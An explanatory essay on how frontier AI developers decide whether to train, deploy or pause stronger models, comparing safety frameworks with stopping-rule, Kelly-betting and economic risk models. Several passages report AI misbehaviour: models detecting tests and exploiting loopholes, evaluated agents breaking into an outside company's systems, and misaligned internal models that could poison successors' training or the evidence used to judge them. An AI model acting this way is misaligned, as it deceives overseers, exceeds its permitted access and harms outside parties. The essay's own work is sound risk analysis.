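# Decision rules for staged release and pauses in frontier AI development

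## The decision to train, use or release a stronger model

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Whenever a developer can build a stronger model, it has to decide whether to train it, who may use it and on what terms. A stronger model can bring revenue, faster research and a lead over rivals. It can also help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and it may act against its developer's intentions in ways that nobody notices in time.

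Theorists have modelled these decisions as a series of gambles and asked when a sensible player would stop. Companies mostly use published policies that specify which protections a model needs if it has particular abilities.

### Where a developer can go on or stop

Training sets a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text and other data, then refine it, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. A run can last for weeks or months, so after starting one, developers have to decide repeatedly whether to continue it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest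 planned run, while staff tightened security and monitoring. On 28 August the company restarted a large run it had held back, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Stopping a training run delays the work and leaves hardware idle, but the developer keeps the saved weights and can later resume training or delete them. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't delete the stolen copy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, therefore calls for strong information security before a developer builds any model that could add to the risk from biological weapons.

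Developers test models while training them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes evaluations of snapshots taken during training, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Such tests inform every later decision, but they have become harder to trust. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

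Testing a model can also cause harm that the developer cannot undo. In the summer of 2026, AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skill.

The next step is use inside the company, which often begins while training is still under way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Some definitions of internal deployment cover only systems that nobody outside can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to define it by the work a model does. They count a model if it does AI research, generates training data, evaluates other models or maintains core infrastructure, even when paying customers have it too. Internal use is attractive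 because it can make staff more productive. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview.

The danger of using a model internally is that it helps to make its successor. A model that is compromised or misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could skew safety research, slip exploitable flaws into code or poison the next model's training data. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists among its main concerns that systems used heavily at AI companies may be able to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge their safety. A company can switch off an internal model in minutes, but the code and data it has produced stay in the pipeline until someone finds what is wrong with them. The decision to use one model can therefore change the risks of the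 next decision.

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a similar check, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Outsiders see little of this stage. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's Code of Practice asks for a description of a model's role in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments.

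In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps, with a decision before each one. Testing showed that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models and could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic withheld general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work. Its safety policy had not required this restriction, and catastrophic risk remained low by the policy's own measures.

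General release opens a model to the paying public, though seldom with all its functions at once. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. A general release remains partly reversible if the weights stay on computers under the company's control, as Astra's did. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can still monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. None of these measures can retrieve instructions that a user has already saved.

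Releasing the weights removes those controls. Anyone who downloads a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them afterwards. A repair reaches only those who choose to install it, and a single copy with its protections removed can reach many people. The largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, though, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Open weights also have benefits, since outside researchers can inspect the model and users such as hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should act on earlier warning signs for an open model than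 for a hosted one, but they do not conclude that developers should keep their weights closed.

### Thresholds, safeguards and pauses

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a document. All twelve documents describe protections for models in use, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Most of these practices began voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires the large frontier developers it covers to publish a framework.

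A capability threshold is a specified dangerous ability that calls for stated safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. The standard example is help with biological weapons. Making one now takes considerable expertise, but a sufficiently capable model could guide a novice through the work. Anthropic sets this threshold at systems that would significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or acquire and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

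A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk at a given level of capability. Two kinds matter here. The first keeps users from getting harmful help from the model. The developer trains the model to refuse, screens requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and pays outsiders to look for ways around both. The second protects the model's weights from theft, because, as Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the refusal training.

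A pause is a halt to training, internal use or release that lasts until a date or until a condition is met. In METR's version of the example, what the developer must halt depends on which safeguard is missing. If it cannot reliably stop users from getting help with weapons, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and develop no further models with such abilities until its security is adequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its requirements by severity. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

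Carnegie Endowment describes the ideal experiment for determining whether a model has reached the threshold: give determined novices the model and basic equipment, give a control group everything except the model, and see who succeeds in producing and releasing the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions on biology. Failing these tests is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing them is much less informative. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

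A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, or of probability of harm, above which a developer should not train, use or release a stronger model. For biological weapons, it might be a maximum yearly chance that somebody uses the model to start an epidemic. Checking whether a model is below that threshold requires testing the model and estimating how many people would try, how often the safeguards would fail, and how well doctors and public health agencies would respond. The AI Futures Project, a group that proposes ways to pace AI development, has suggested a general limit, for example a 1 percent existential risk per company per month in the judgment of outside assessors. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) Gan (2026) builds an economic model around that proposal in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

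### Hazard and probability

Hazard is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Gan separates state hazard, which builds up the longer a model is in use, from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger model. Hazard adds up over time, so a constant hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 after a year.

Probabilities do not add in the same way, because a catastrophe that has already happened cannot happen again in a later month. To convert, cut the year into many short spells. The chance of getting through any one of them is one minus a very small number, and the chance of getting through them all is the product. As the spells shrink, that product approaches e^(−H), where e is the constant 2.718. The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

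P = 1 − e^(−H)

With H = 0.12 this comes to about 11 percent, slightly less than the 12 percent given by simple addition, and the gap grows as H rises. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent during a full-speed advance to systems that outdo top experts at nearly everything, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The 75 percent estimate is the group's judgment, and there are no past cases to check it against.

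The formula also shows that a monthly limit can allow a high cumulative risk. A company that stayed exactly at 1 percent a month for five years would accumulate a hazard of 0.6, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe, without exceeding the limit.

### Two traditions

The gambling approach begins with stopping problems, a branch of probability theory. After each round, a player sees how things stand and chooses whether to keep the winnings or play on. A stopping rule, fixed in advance, states the conditions under which the player stops. In the sequential gamble, the version relevant here, each step brings a gain if it goes well and ends the game if it goes badly. Writers on existential risk warn that a gamble that looks worth taking once can lead to near-certain ruin if repeated. Even a 1 percent chance of ruin per round leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred rounds. Economists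 have studied related questions since the 1970s, beginning with environmental catastrophes whose probability depends on what a planner does. More recently, as Gan recounts, they have asked how much existential risk to accept in return for the growth that AI might bring.

The companies' approach dates from 2023, when some people thought AI might soon be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it was too early to worry. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a commitment that both camps could accept because it would apply only if the dangerous abilities appeared. The Carnegie Endowment describes the general form of these if-then commitments as follows: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay its work if necessary to put them in place. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's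 RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, though Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and offered them as a first step that companies could take before regulation.

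A player with a good stopping rule compares what the next step would add with everything it puts at risk, and stops when the risk outweighs the gain. A developer with an if-then commitment checks whether a model has crossed a set threshold and whether the matching safeguards are ready. If they are, it may proceed, however many steps it has already taken and however little the next one would add. Does a developer that follows its safety framework stop when a good stopping rule would require it to?

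## Development modelled as a series of gambles

In the simplest sequential gamble, the player has already secured something worth V. The next step either adds a gain, g, or, with probability p, wipes out everything. Stopping keeps V, while going on is worth (1 − p)(V + g) on average. A player who wants the highest average result should therefore go on only if

(1 − p)(V + g) > V

which is the same as

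p < g/(V + g)

With 100 secured and 10 to gain, the player should accept a risk of up to about 9 percent. With 1,000 secured and the same 10 to gain, the limit falls to just under 1 percent. If the risk p and the gain g never change, a player who keeps winning should eventually stop, once the secured winnings V reach g(1 − p)/p.

That stopping point disappears if the gains grow in proportion to the winnings. Suppose every success adds half of what the player already has. The limit on p is then one third, however large V becomes, so a player facing a 10 percent risk at each step should always continue. But the chance of surviving n independent steps is (1 − p)^n, which is about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred steps at 10 percent, so a player who keeps following this rule will almost certainly end with nothing, even though the rule looks sensible at every step.

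The rule also accounts for only one step at a time. Suppose a player with 100 faces two steps, each with a 10 percent risk of losing everything. The first adds 5 and the second adds 200. The first step alone is a bad bet because it leaves the player with 94.5 on average, but taking both leaves 0.81 × 305, or about 247. A developer might likewise accept a poor gamble on one model because it makes a much more valuable model possible.

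### The dice game and the highest banker

A press-your-luck dice game gives a numerical example of this. Somebody throws a die every 20 seconds, and the throws add to a running total shared by six players. Between throws, any player may bank, which fixes their score for the turn at the current total. If a 6 comes up, everyone who hasn't banked scores nothing for that turn.

The chance of losing is 1/6, and the other five faces add 3 on average. The formula gives 1/6 < 3/(V + 3), so a player maximising points per turn throws again below 15 and banks above it. At exactly 15 the two choices are equally good, so the player may as well stop. A player who follows this rule still goes bust in about 62 percent of turns. That is tolerable in a dice game because the player gets another turn and keeps the points from earlier ones.

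The full rules add a bonus of ten points for whoever banks the most, and nobody gets it if there is a tie. Suppose all six players plan to bank at 15. A player who stays in for one more throw has a five in six chance of finishing alone at the top, with an average of 28 points including the bonus. The expected score is therefore 23.3 points, against 15 for banking with the rest. A successful extra throw now adds 13 points on average rather than 3, so it pays to stay in for one more throw at any total below 65, as long as the others all bank. But the others can make the same calculation, and if they all stay in, everyone runs the extra risk and the bonus may go to nobody.

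*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a version of this contest in which three AI companies compete for a commercial prize during the "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the companies get through the takeoff in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent, mainly because slower companies have more time to learn how to make their models safe.

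Both the 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that speed, then worked out how much slower the same companies would go if they acted together. So the model can't confirm that companies race this fast, but it indicates that the wish to arrive first could account for much of the danger. In the dice game, a player who has banked 15 is safe from the next 6, but in Gan's model a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have. Each company therefore bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds.

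### A clean record

Dice players know the odds, but the AI Launch Game, a tabletop game on the same principle, shows what can happen when the odds change during play. Each player runs a research organisation with a program that can improve other programs, including itself. Each turn represents a year. The program starts with a power of 101, and a player who spends a turn on power squares that number, divides it by 100 and rounds up to three significant figures. Over the first eight turns, power goes 101, 103, 107, 115, 133, 177, 314, 986. The next three values are 9,730, 947,000 and almost nine billion.

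Every turn, each player who has chosen not to launch the program rolls a die and adds one. If the result is smaller than the exponent of the program's power (2 for numbers in the hundreds, 3 for thousands and so on), the program launches itself. This cannot happen in the first eight turns. The chance is 1/6 on the ninth turn and 1/2 on the tenth, and the launch is certain on the eleventh.

A player who had never read the rules could estimate the danger from experience using a standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a first accident after n safe turns at 1/(n + 2). This estimate falls from 10 percent after eight safe turns to 9 percent after nine and 8 percent after ten, while the real chance rises from 17 percent to 50 and then 100. Other players have even less informative evidence, because a program that launches unannounced continues to conceal its launch.

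The rules also reward delaying safety work. A turn spent on safety multiplies the program's safety score by its power divided by 100, so the same turn raises the score by about 1 percent at the start but multiplies it almost tenfold at a power of 986. The best plan is to wait until just before the danger begins, but a player who doesn't know when that is risks starting too late.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) makes a similar complaint about companies' pre-release tests. No model had caused a society-scale disaster by then, but Häggström, a mathematician, attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities, which had not yet seriously challenged the tests.

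### Why the average misleads

Scott Alexander's essay *Kelly Bets On Civilization* describes a gambler with $1,000 who can bet double or nothing on coin flips and guesses right 75 percent of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything on every flip gives the highest average return. After forty flips, the average is about $11 billion, but the gambler is broke in all but one run in 100,000, in which every guess is right and the gambler ends with about a quadrillion dollars.

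*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) recounts how John Kelly, working with horse races, dealt with this problem by maximising the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money instead of its expected amount. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the money on an even bet, a win multiplies the total by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. With a winning probability w, the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

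w ln(1 + f) + (1 − w) ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 2w − 1. If w is 75 percent, the gambler should stake half their money each time. Thirty wins and ten losses then turn $1,000 into about $187,000, whereas a gambler who stakes everything loses it all at the first wrong guess. As *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out, someone maximising expected wealth bets the maximum even on a coin that is only slightly favourable, while Kelly's rule calls for a stake of twice the edge, which is small when the edge is small. Many gamblers and investors find even the Kelly stake too risky and bet only part of it.

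Alexander uses the rule to answer an argument by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist. Aaronson argued that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s believed they were saving the world but left it dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and most other technologies, because society can lose a bet on one of them and carry on. But he says pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is "betting 100%". At even odds, a world that tries ten things like nuclear power probably ends up rich after a few terrible accidents, while one that tries ten things like AI has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. The even odds are only for illustration, and the argument depends more on repeating the gamble than on high odds of disaster each time.

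One could treat AI development as thousands of separate bets, one for each project. A Kelly bettor would start with small projects and expand if they went well. This strategy works for projects that can fail without destroying everything else. If each project carries some chance of killing everyone, making the projects smaller may lower that chance, but each one still puts everyone's lives at stake.

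Kelly's rule cannot set an acceptable p for such bets either. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule forbids any chance of total loss, however small, and nobody follows that standard in practice. Alexander accepts that the first vaccination had a tiny chance of producing a pathogen that killed everyone, but does not think people should have refused it.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) takes the stricter position that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable, because repeated small risks end in ruin with probability 1. If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand risk, the chance of ruin reaches one half after about 6,900 exposures. But ruin is certain only if the risks don't shrink too fast. If the first step carries a 1 percent risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one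 before, the chance of surviving an endless series of these steps is about 98 percent.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* compares repeated extinction risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars per round survived. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 83 million, and raising the prize to a billion dollars doesn't change the odds. The essay argues that humanity must refuse such risks from now on, because anyone persuaded to take one risk and refuse later ones will find the case for the next just as persuasive.

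This is a fair warning about promises to stop later, though a player can fix a later stopping point in advance, as the dice player does at 15. The essay makes exceptions for AI that lowers other extinction risks by more than it adds and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction. A commenter objects more fundamentally that success with AI might bring lasting safety and end the series of draws. The number of steps would then be finite, and the relevant risk would be the total up to the last one. The objection helps a developer only if its next model is close to that end. If five more generations have to follow, the total must include their risks.

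### Growth against extinction

So far the stakes have been points and dollars. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the first of two models, society runs an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a risk of extinction, δ. Society should continue as long as

δ < g/v

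where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. This is the stopping formula again, for steps so small that the gain hardly changes the total. Jones, an economist at Stanford, puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, which makes v roughly 6. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, the limit on risk would start at about 1.7 percent a year.

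As people grow richer, v rises and the limit falls. The speed of the fall depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility), which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, and people who are already comfortable are close to it.

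With a risk of 1 percent a year and log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period is one in three. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. At 2 percent a year, the risk exceeds the limit from the start, so society should never run the AI with either coefficient. Jones says both annual risks are made up for illustration. A difference of one percentage point, well within the disagreement among experts, changes the log-utility answer from 40 years to none.

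The second model replaces the annual risk with a single one, taken at the moment society adopts AI. It also lets AI bring infinite consumption at once or halve mortality, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. These are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting according to Jones:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
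| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little. Longer life adds much more because it is measured in the same units as the risk of death. A 10 percent risk can therefore be acceptable if AI is expected to extend lives, but outrageous if it is expected only to make people richer.

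Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world growing at 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once or brings rapid growth. If that growth is 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, their planner accepts up to a 45 percent risk of extinction under log utility, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion coefficient of 1. The maximum acceptable risk falls to 0.28 percent at a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001 percent at 2.

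These limits are far below Jones's, mostly because of a choice of units. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has zero value. At a coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. I would not rely on the limits to the third decimal place, but in both papers the acceptable risk drops sharply once the coefficient exceeds 1.

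### Using a one-off answer again and again

If a developer accepted Jones's 4.9 percent risk of extinction for each new model, humanity would be slightly more likely extinct than alive after fourteen models. Häggström raises this objection to what Aaronson calls the Faust parameter, the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson sets his own at 2 percent because he thinks AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström argues that if this risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude and Gemini. At 2 percent per release, the chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases.

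Recalculating the risk limit after every success helps contain the total risk, because each success leaves more to lose. Suppose welfare is worth U₀ now and would rise to U₁ after one success and U₂ after another. A planner who maximises expected welfare accepts the first gamble only if the chance of surviving it is at least U₀/U₁, and the second only if that chance is at least U₁/U₂. The chance of surviving both is the product of the two, so it is at least U₀/U₂. For a series of n gambles, the intermediate terms cancel in the same way, and the overall chance of survival is at least U₀/Uₙ. If welfare has an upper limit, this chance cannot fall below U₀ divided by that limit. With a coefficient of 2 in Jones's second model, no series of gains in consumption alone could justify a total risk above 7.1 percent, judged from today's starting point.

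The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer lives. In one of Jones's examples, a planner who gives future people full weight accepts up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double life expectancy. If offered ten doublings in a row, each with a 49 percent risk, that planner would accept them all, like a gambler who stakes everything on every flip. Together, the ten gambles would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 102,400, but humanity would have about a 1 in 840 chance of surviving them. The planner would be more cautious if additional years of life had diminishing value, as consumption already does in the model.

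Jones acknowledges other reasons why the cut-offs may be too high. Safety research might lower the risk while society waits. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would disagree.

### Whose stake it is

The player in the formula owns the stake, but Häggström starts from a case where the player does not. You are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. The driver at least asked you, whereas AI companies put billions of people at risk without asking them, and nobody can calculate those odds as precisely.

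V, the value at stake, is larger for society as a whole than for a single company. Suppose a company has 10 at stake and can gain 1 from its next model. Counting only its own gains and losses, it should accept a risk of up to 9 percent. If people everywhere, the company included, have 1,000 at stake and stand to gain 5, the limit is 0.5 percent. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and chief executives, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk.

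It is less clear what consent would require. Doctors need it from each patient, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, almost nothing would get built. Häggström accepts this objection and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know what is at stake. Most large technologies have arrived without such consent. I think the argument is still a good objection to a company computing an acceptable risk from its own gains and losses, because no level of consent makes the company's V the right one for everyone else.

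### What the formula takes for granted

The first assumption is that the player knows p. For a single step, an unsure player can use an average of the plausible values, but someone has to supply those values without any record of past extinctions. Häggström would put the burden on developers to show before release that the risk is small.

The formula also treats p as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, objects to this, recalling people who imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster, and calling that view fundamentally wrong. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, people can make the risks very small, though never zero.

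Amodei is right that a fixed p leaves out the most important thing a developer can do, which is to reduce it. But a developer that has done all it can still has some p left when it decides whether to proceed. The formula applies to that remainder, and the step is worth taking if the remainder is small enough. Amodei's argument is a reason to work on the risk, but a developer can't assume from it that the work has succeeded. The argument also covers only the choices that a developer controls, and a rival may make worse ones.

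In the basic model, the player learns nothing from surviving a step and cannot resume after stopping. A real developer can learn from a weaker AI system how to make the next one safer, so a step may be worth taking for the information alone. The developer can also pause for six months, do safety work and start again with a lower p.

Development usually involves more than one player. The companies in Gan's model race because each wants to arrive first, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a shared danger can also hold rivals back. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At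 intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before anyone notices. These results give some hope for restraint without a regulator, but only if the firms recognise when the danger is high.

Finally, the basic model has only one kind of failure, the loss of everything. Many AI accidents would destroy much less. If a failure costs a fraction L of what the player has, the condition becomes

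p < g/(g + LV)

With 100 secured and 10 to gain, a gamble is worth taking at up to a 50 percent chance of failure if failure would lose a tenth of the total, but only up to 9 percent if it would lose everything. People can also survive smaller failures and learn from them. A developer therefore needs to know how bad a failure could be as well as how likely it is. An estimate that mixes recoverable accidents with extinction will lead to too much caution about accidents or too little about extinction.

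The compounding formula, (1 − p)^n, also requires the steps to be independent, so that one hidden flaw does not determine the outcome of several at once.

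## What changes when the risky steps are not independent

A developer could put the risk of each new model at 10 percent for two different reasons. Each model might have its own independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Or the developer might not know whether its alignment methods work. Statisticians call uncertainty from randomness aleatory and uncertainty from ignorance about a fixed fact epistemic. The next model is equally risky in both cases, but the total risk over a long series of models differs.

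If the risks are separate, the chance of surviving ten steps is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. Now suppose that the risk per step is zero if the methods work and 20 percent if they don't, that both possibilities are equally likely, and that whichever is true holds for every model. The average risk is still 10 percent, but the chance of surviving ten steps is now

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.55

Survival is more likely than it would be with independent steps because all the disasters occur in the half of cases where the methods don't work. In those cases, the developer has an 89 percent chance of disaster within ten steps.

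Ten safe steps should also make the developer more confident in its methods. Ten safe steps in a row are certain if the methods work but have only an 11 percent chance if they are flawed, so the chance that they are flawed falls from one half to just under 10 percent. Flawed methods fail on one step in five, which puts the risk of the eleventh step at about 2 percent. If the steps were independent, the eleventh would be as dangerous as the first.

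The difference can reverse a decision. A player with 100 secured and 5 to gain should accept a risk of at most just under 5 percent, which means refusing a step with a 10 percent risk but taking one with a 2 percent risk.

### The general rule

When p is unknown but the same at every step, the chance of surviving n steps is the average of (1 − p)^n over the possible values of p. For two or more steps this expression curves upwards as p varies. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about such curves, states that the average of the curve is at least as high as the curve at the average:

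E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − E[p])^n

Here E stands for the average. So when all the steps share the same unknown p, survival is at least as likely as when the risks are separate and have the same average. Over two steps the gain equals the variance of p, which in the example raises survival only from 81 to 82 percent. Over ten steps the gain is 20 percentage points.

Few developers will have just two values of p in mind. A beta distribution spreads belief over every value between 0 and 1, and has two settings, a and b, which work like an imaginary track record of a failures and b successes. The average risk is a/(a + b). Each real success adds one to b, so after n safe steps the estimated risk of the next one is

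a/(a + b + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. With a = 1 and b = 9, the estimate starts at 10 percent and falls to 5 percent after ten safe steps. With a = 10 and b = 90, it also starts at 10 percent but falls only to about 9 percent after the same ten steps, because the developer started with a much firmer opinion.

| Belief about the risk per step | Survive 10 steps | Survive 100 steps | Risk of step 11 after ten safe steps |
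|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 10% |
| Beta, a = 1 and b = 9 | 47% | 8% | 5% |
| 0 or 20%, equally likely | 55% | 50% | 2% |

All three beliefs have the same average, so a developer that reports only "10 percent" leaves out most of the information needed for a stopping rule. The long-run figures are also sensitive to small changes in these beliefs. The 50 percent in the last row assumes the risk might be exactly zero. If the lower value is 1 percent instead, the chance of surviving a hundred steps drops to 18 percent.

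### When a safe record reassures too much

The fall from 10 percent to 2 percent assumes that every step tests the same fact and that the fact never changes. But alignment methods may work up to some level of capability and then fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of training on human ratings. Once a model makes statements that people can't check, raters can no longer reward the true ones.

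Suppose the methods will fail at one of the next twenty generations, each equally likely. The first generation then carries a 5 percent risk. After ten safe generations, only ten possible failure points remain, so the eleventh carries a 10 percent risk. After nineteen safe generations, failure at the twentieth is certain. A developer that updates correctly therefore raises its estimate of the next generation's risk after each success, much as the true danger rises in the AI Launch Game.

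A model can also become better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to date, but also as better at working around restrictions and more autonomous in use than any earlier model.

New steps may also differ in kind from earlier ones. Ten safe chatbots are weak evidence that a system that runs code unsupervised for days will be safe. The developer might put the risk at about 2 percent if its old record applies to the new system, and at 10 percent if it does not. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, its estimate should be about 6 percent.

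Some failures take time to show. If harm appears only two steps after the model that caused it, a developer that has taken ten steps has seen the results of only eight. The risk of the next step is then about 3 percent, and there is also a 5 percent chance that one of the last two models has already caused a disaster nobody has noticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, and raised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. Anyone who counted those months as evidence of safety was relying on classifiers that had a gap.

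The hardest case is a flawed model that helps to train or assess its successor, because the flaw can then affect both the next model and the evidence about it. The developer in the earlier example thinks its methods are as likely to be flawed as not. If an independent assessor would notice a flaw at 20 percent of steps, ten clean reports would cut the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to about 10 percent. If the assessor is a model with the same flaw and would notice it at only 2 percent of steps, ten clean reports would cut that chance only to about 45 percent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. People may therefore come to rely on AI assessors just as those assessors become more likely to miss the same problems as the models they assess.

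### What survivors could have seen

Nobody can observe their own extinction, so some philosophers and scientists think a record of survival is almost no evidence of safety. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives the example of the asteroid that struck Earth 65 million years ago. Only impacts in a narrow range would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to humans, so any humans who studied their past would find an impact in that range.

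Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Each period then has a 50 percent chance of no eruption and a 5 percent chance of an eruption that life survives. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about one period in eleven, although the true rate is one in two. If every eruption were fatal, survivors would find none, whatever the true rate. On this view, ten safe AI models are no evidence about the risk of extinction, and the eleventh step still carries a 10 percent risk.

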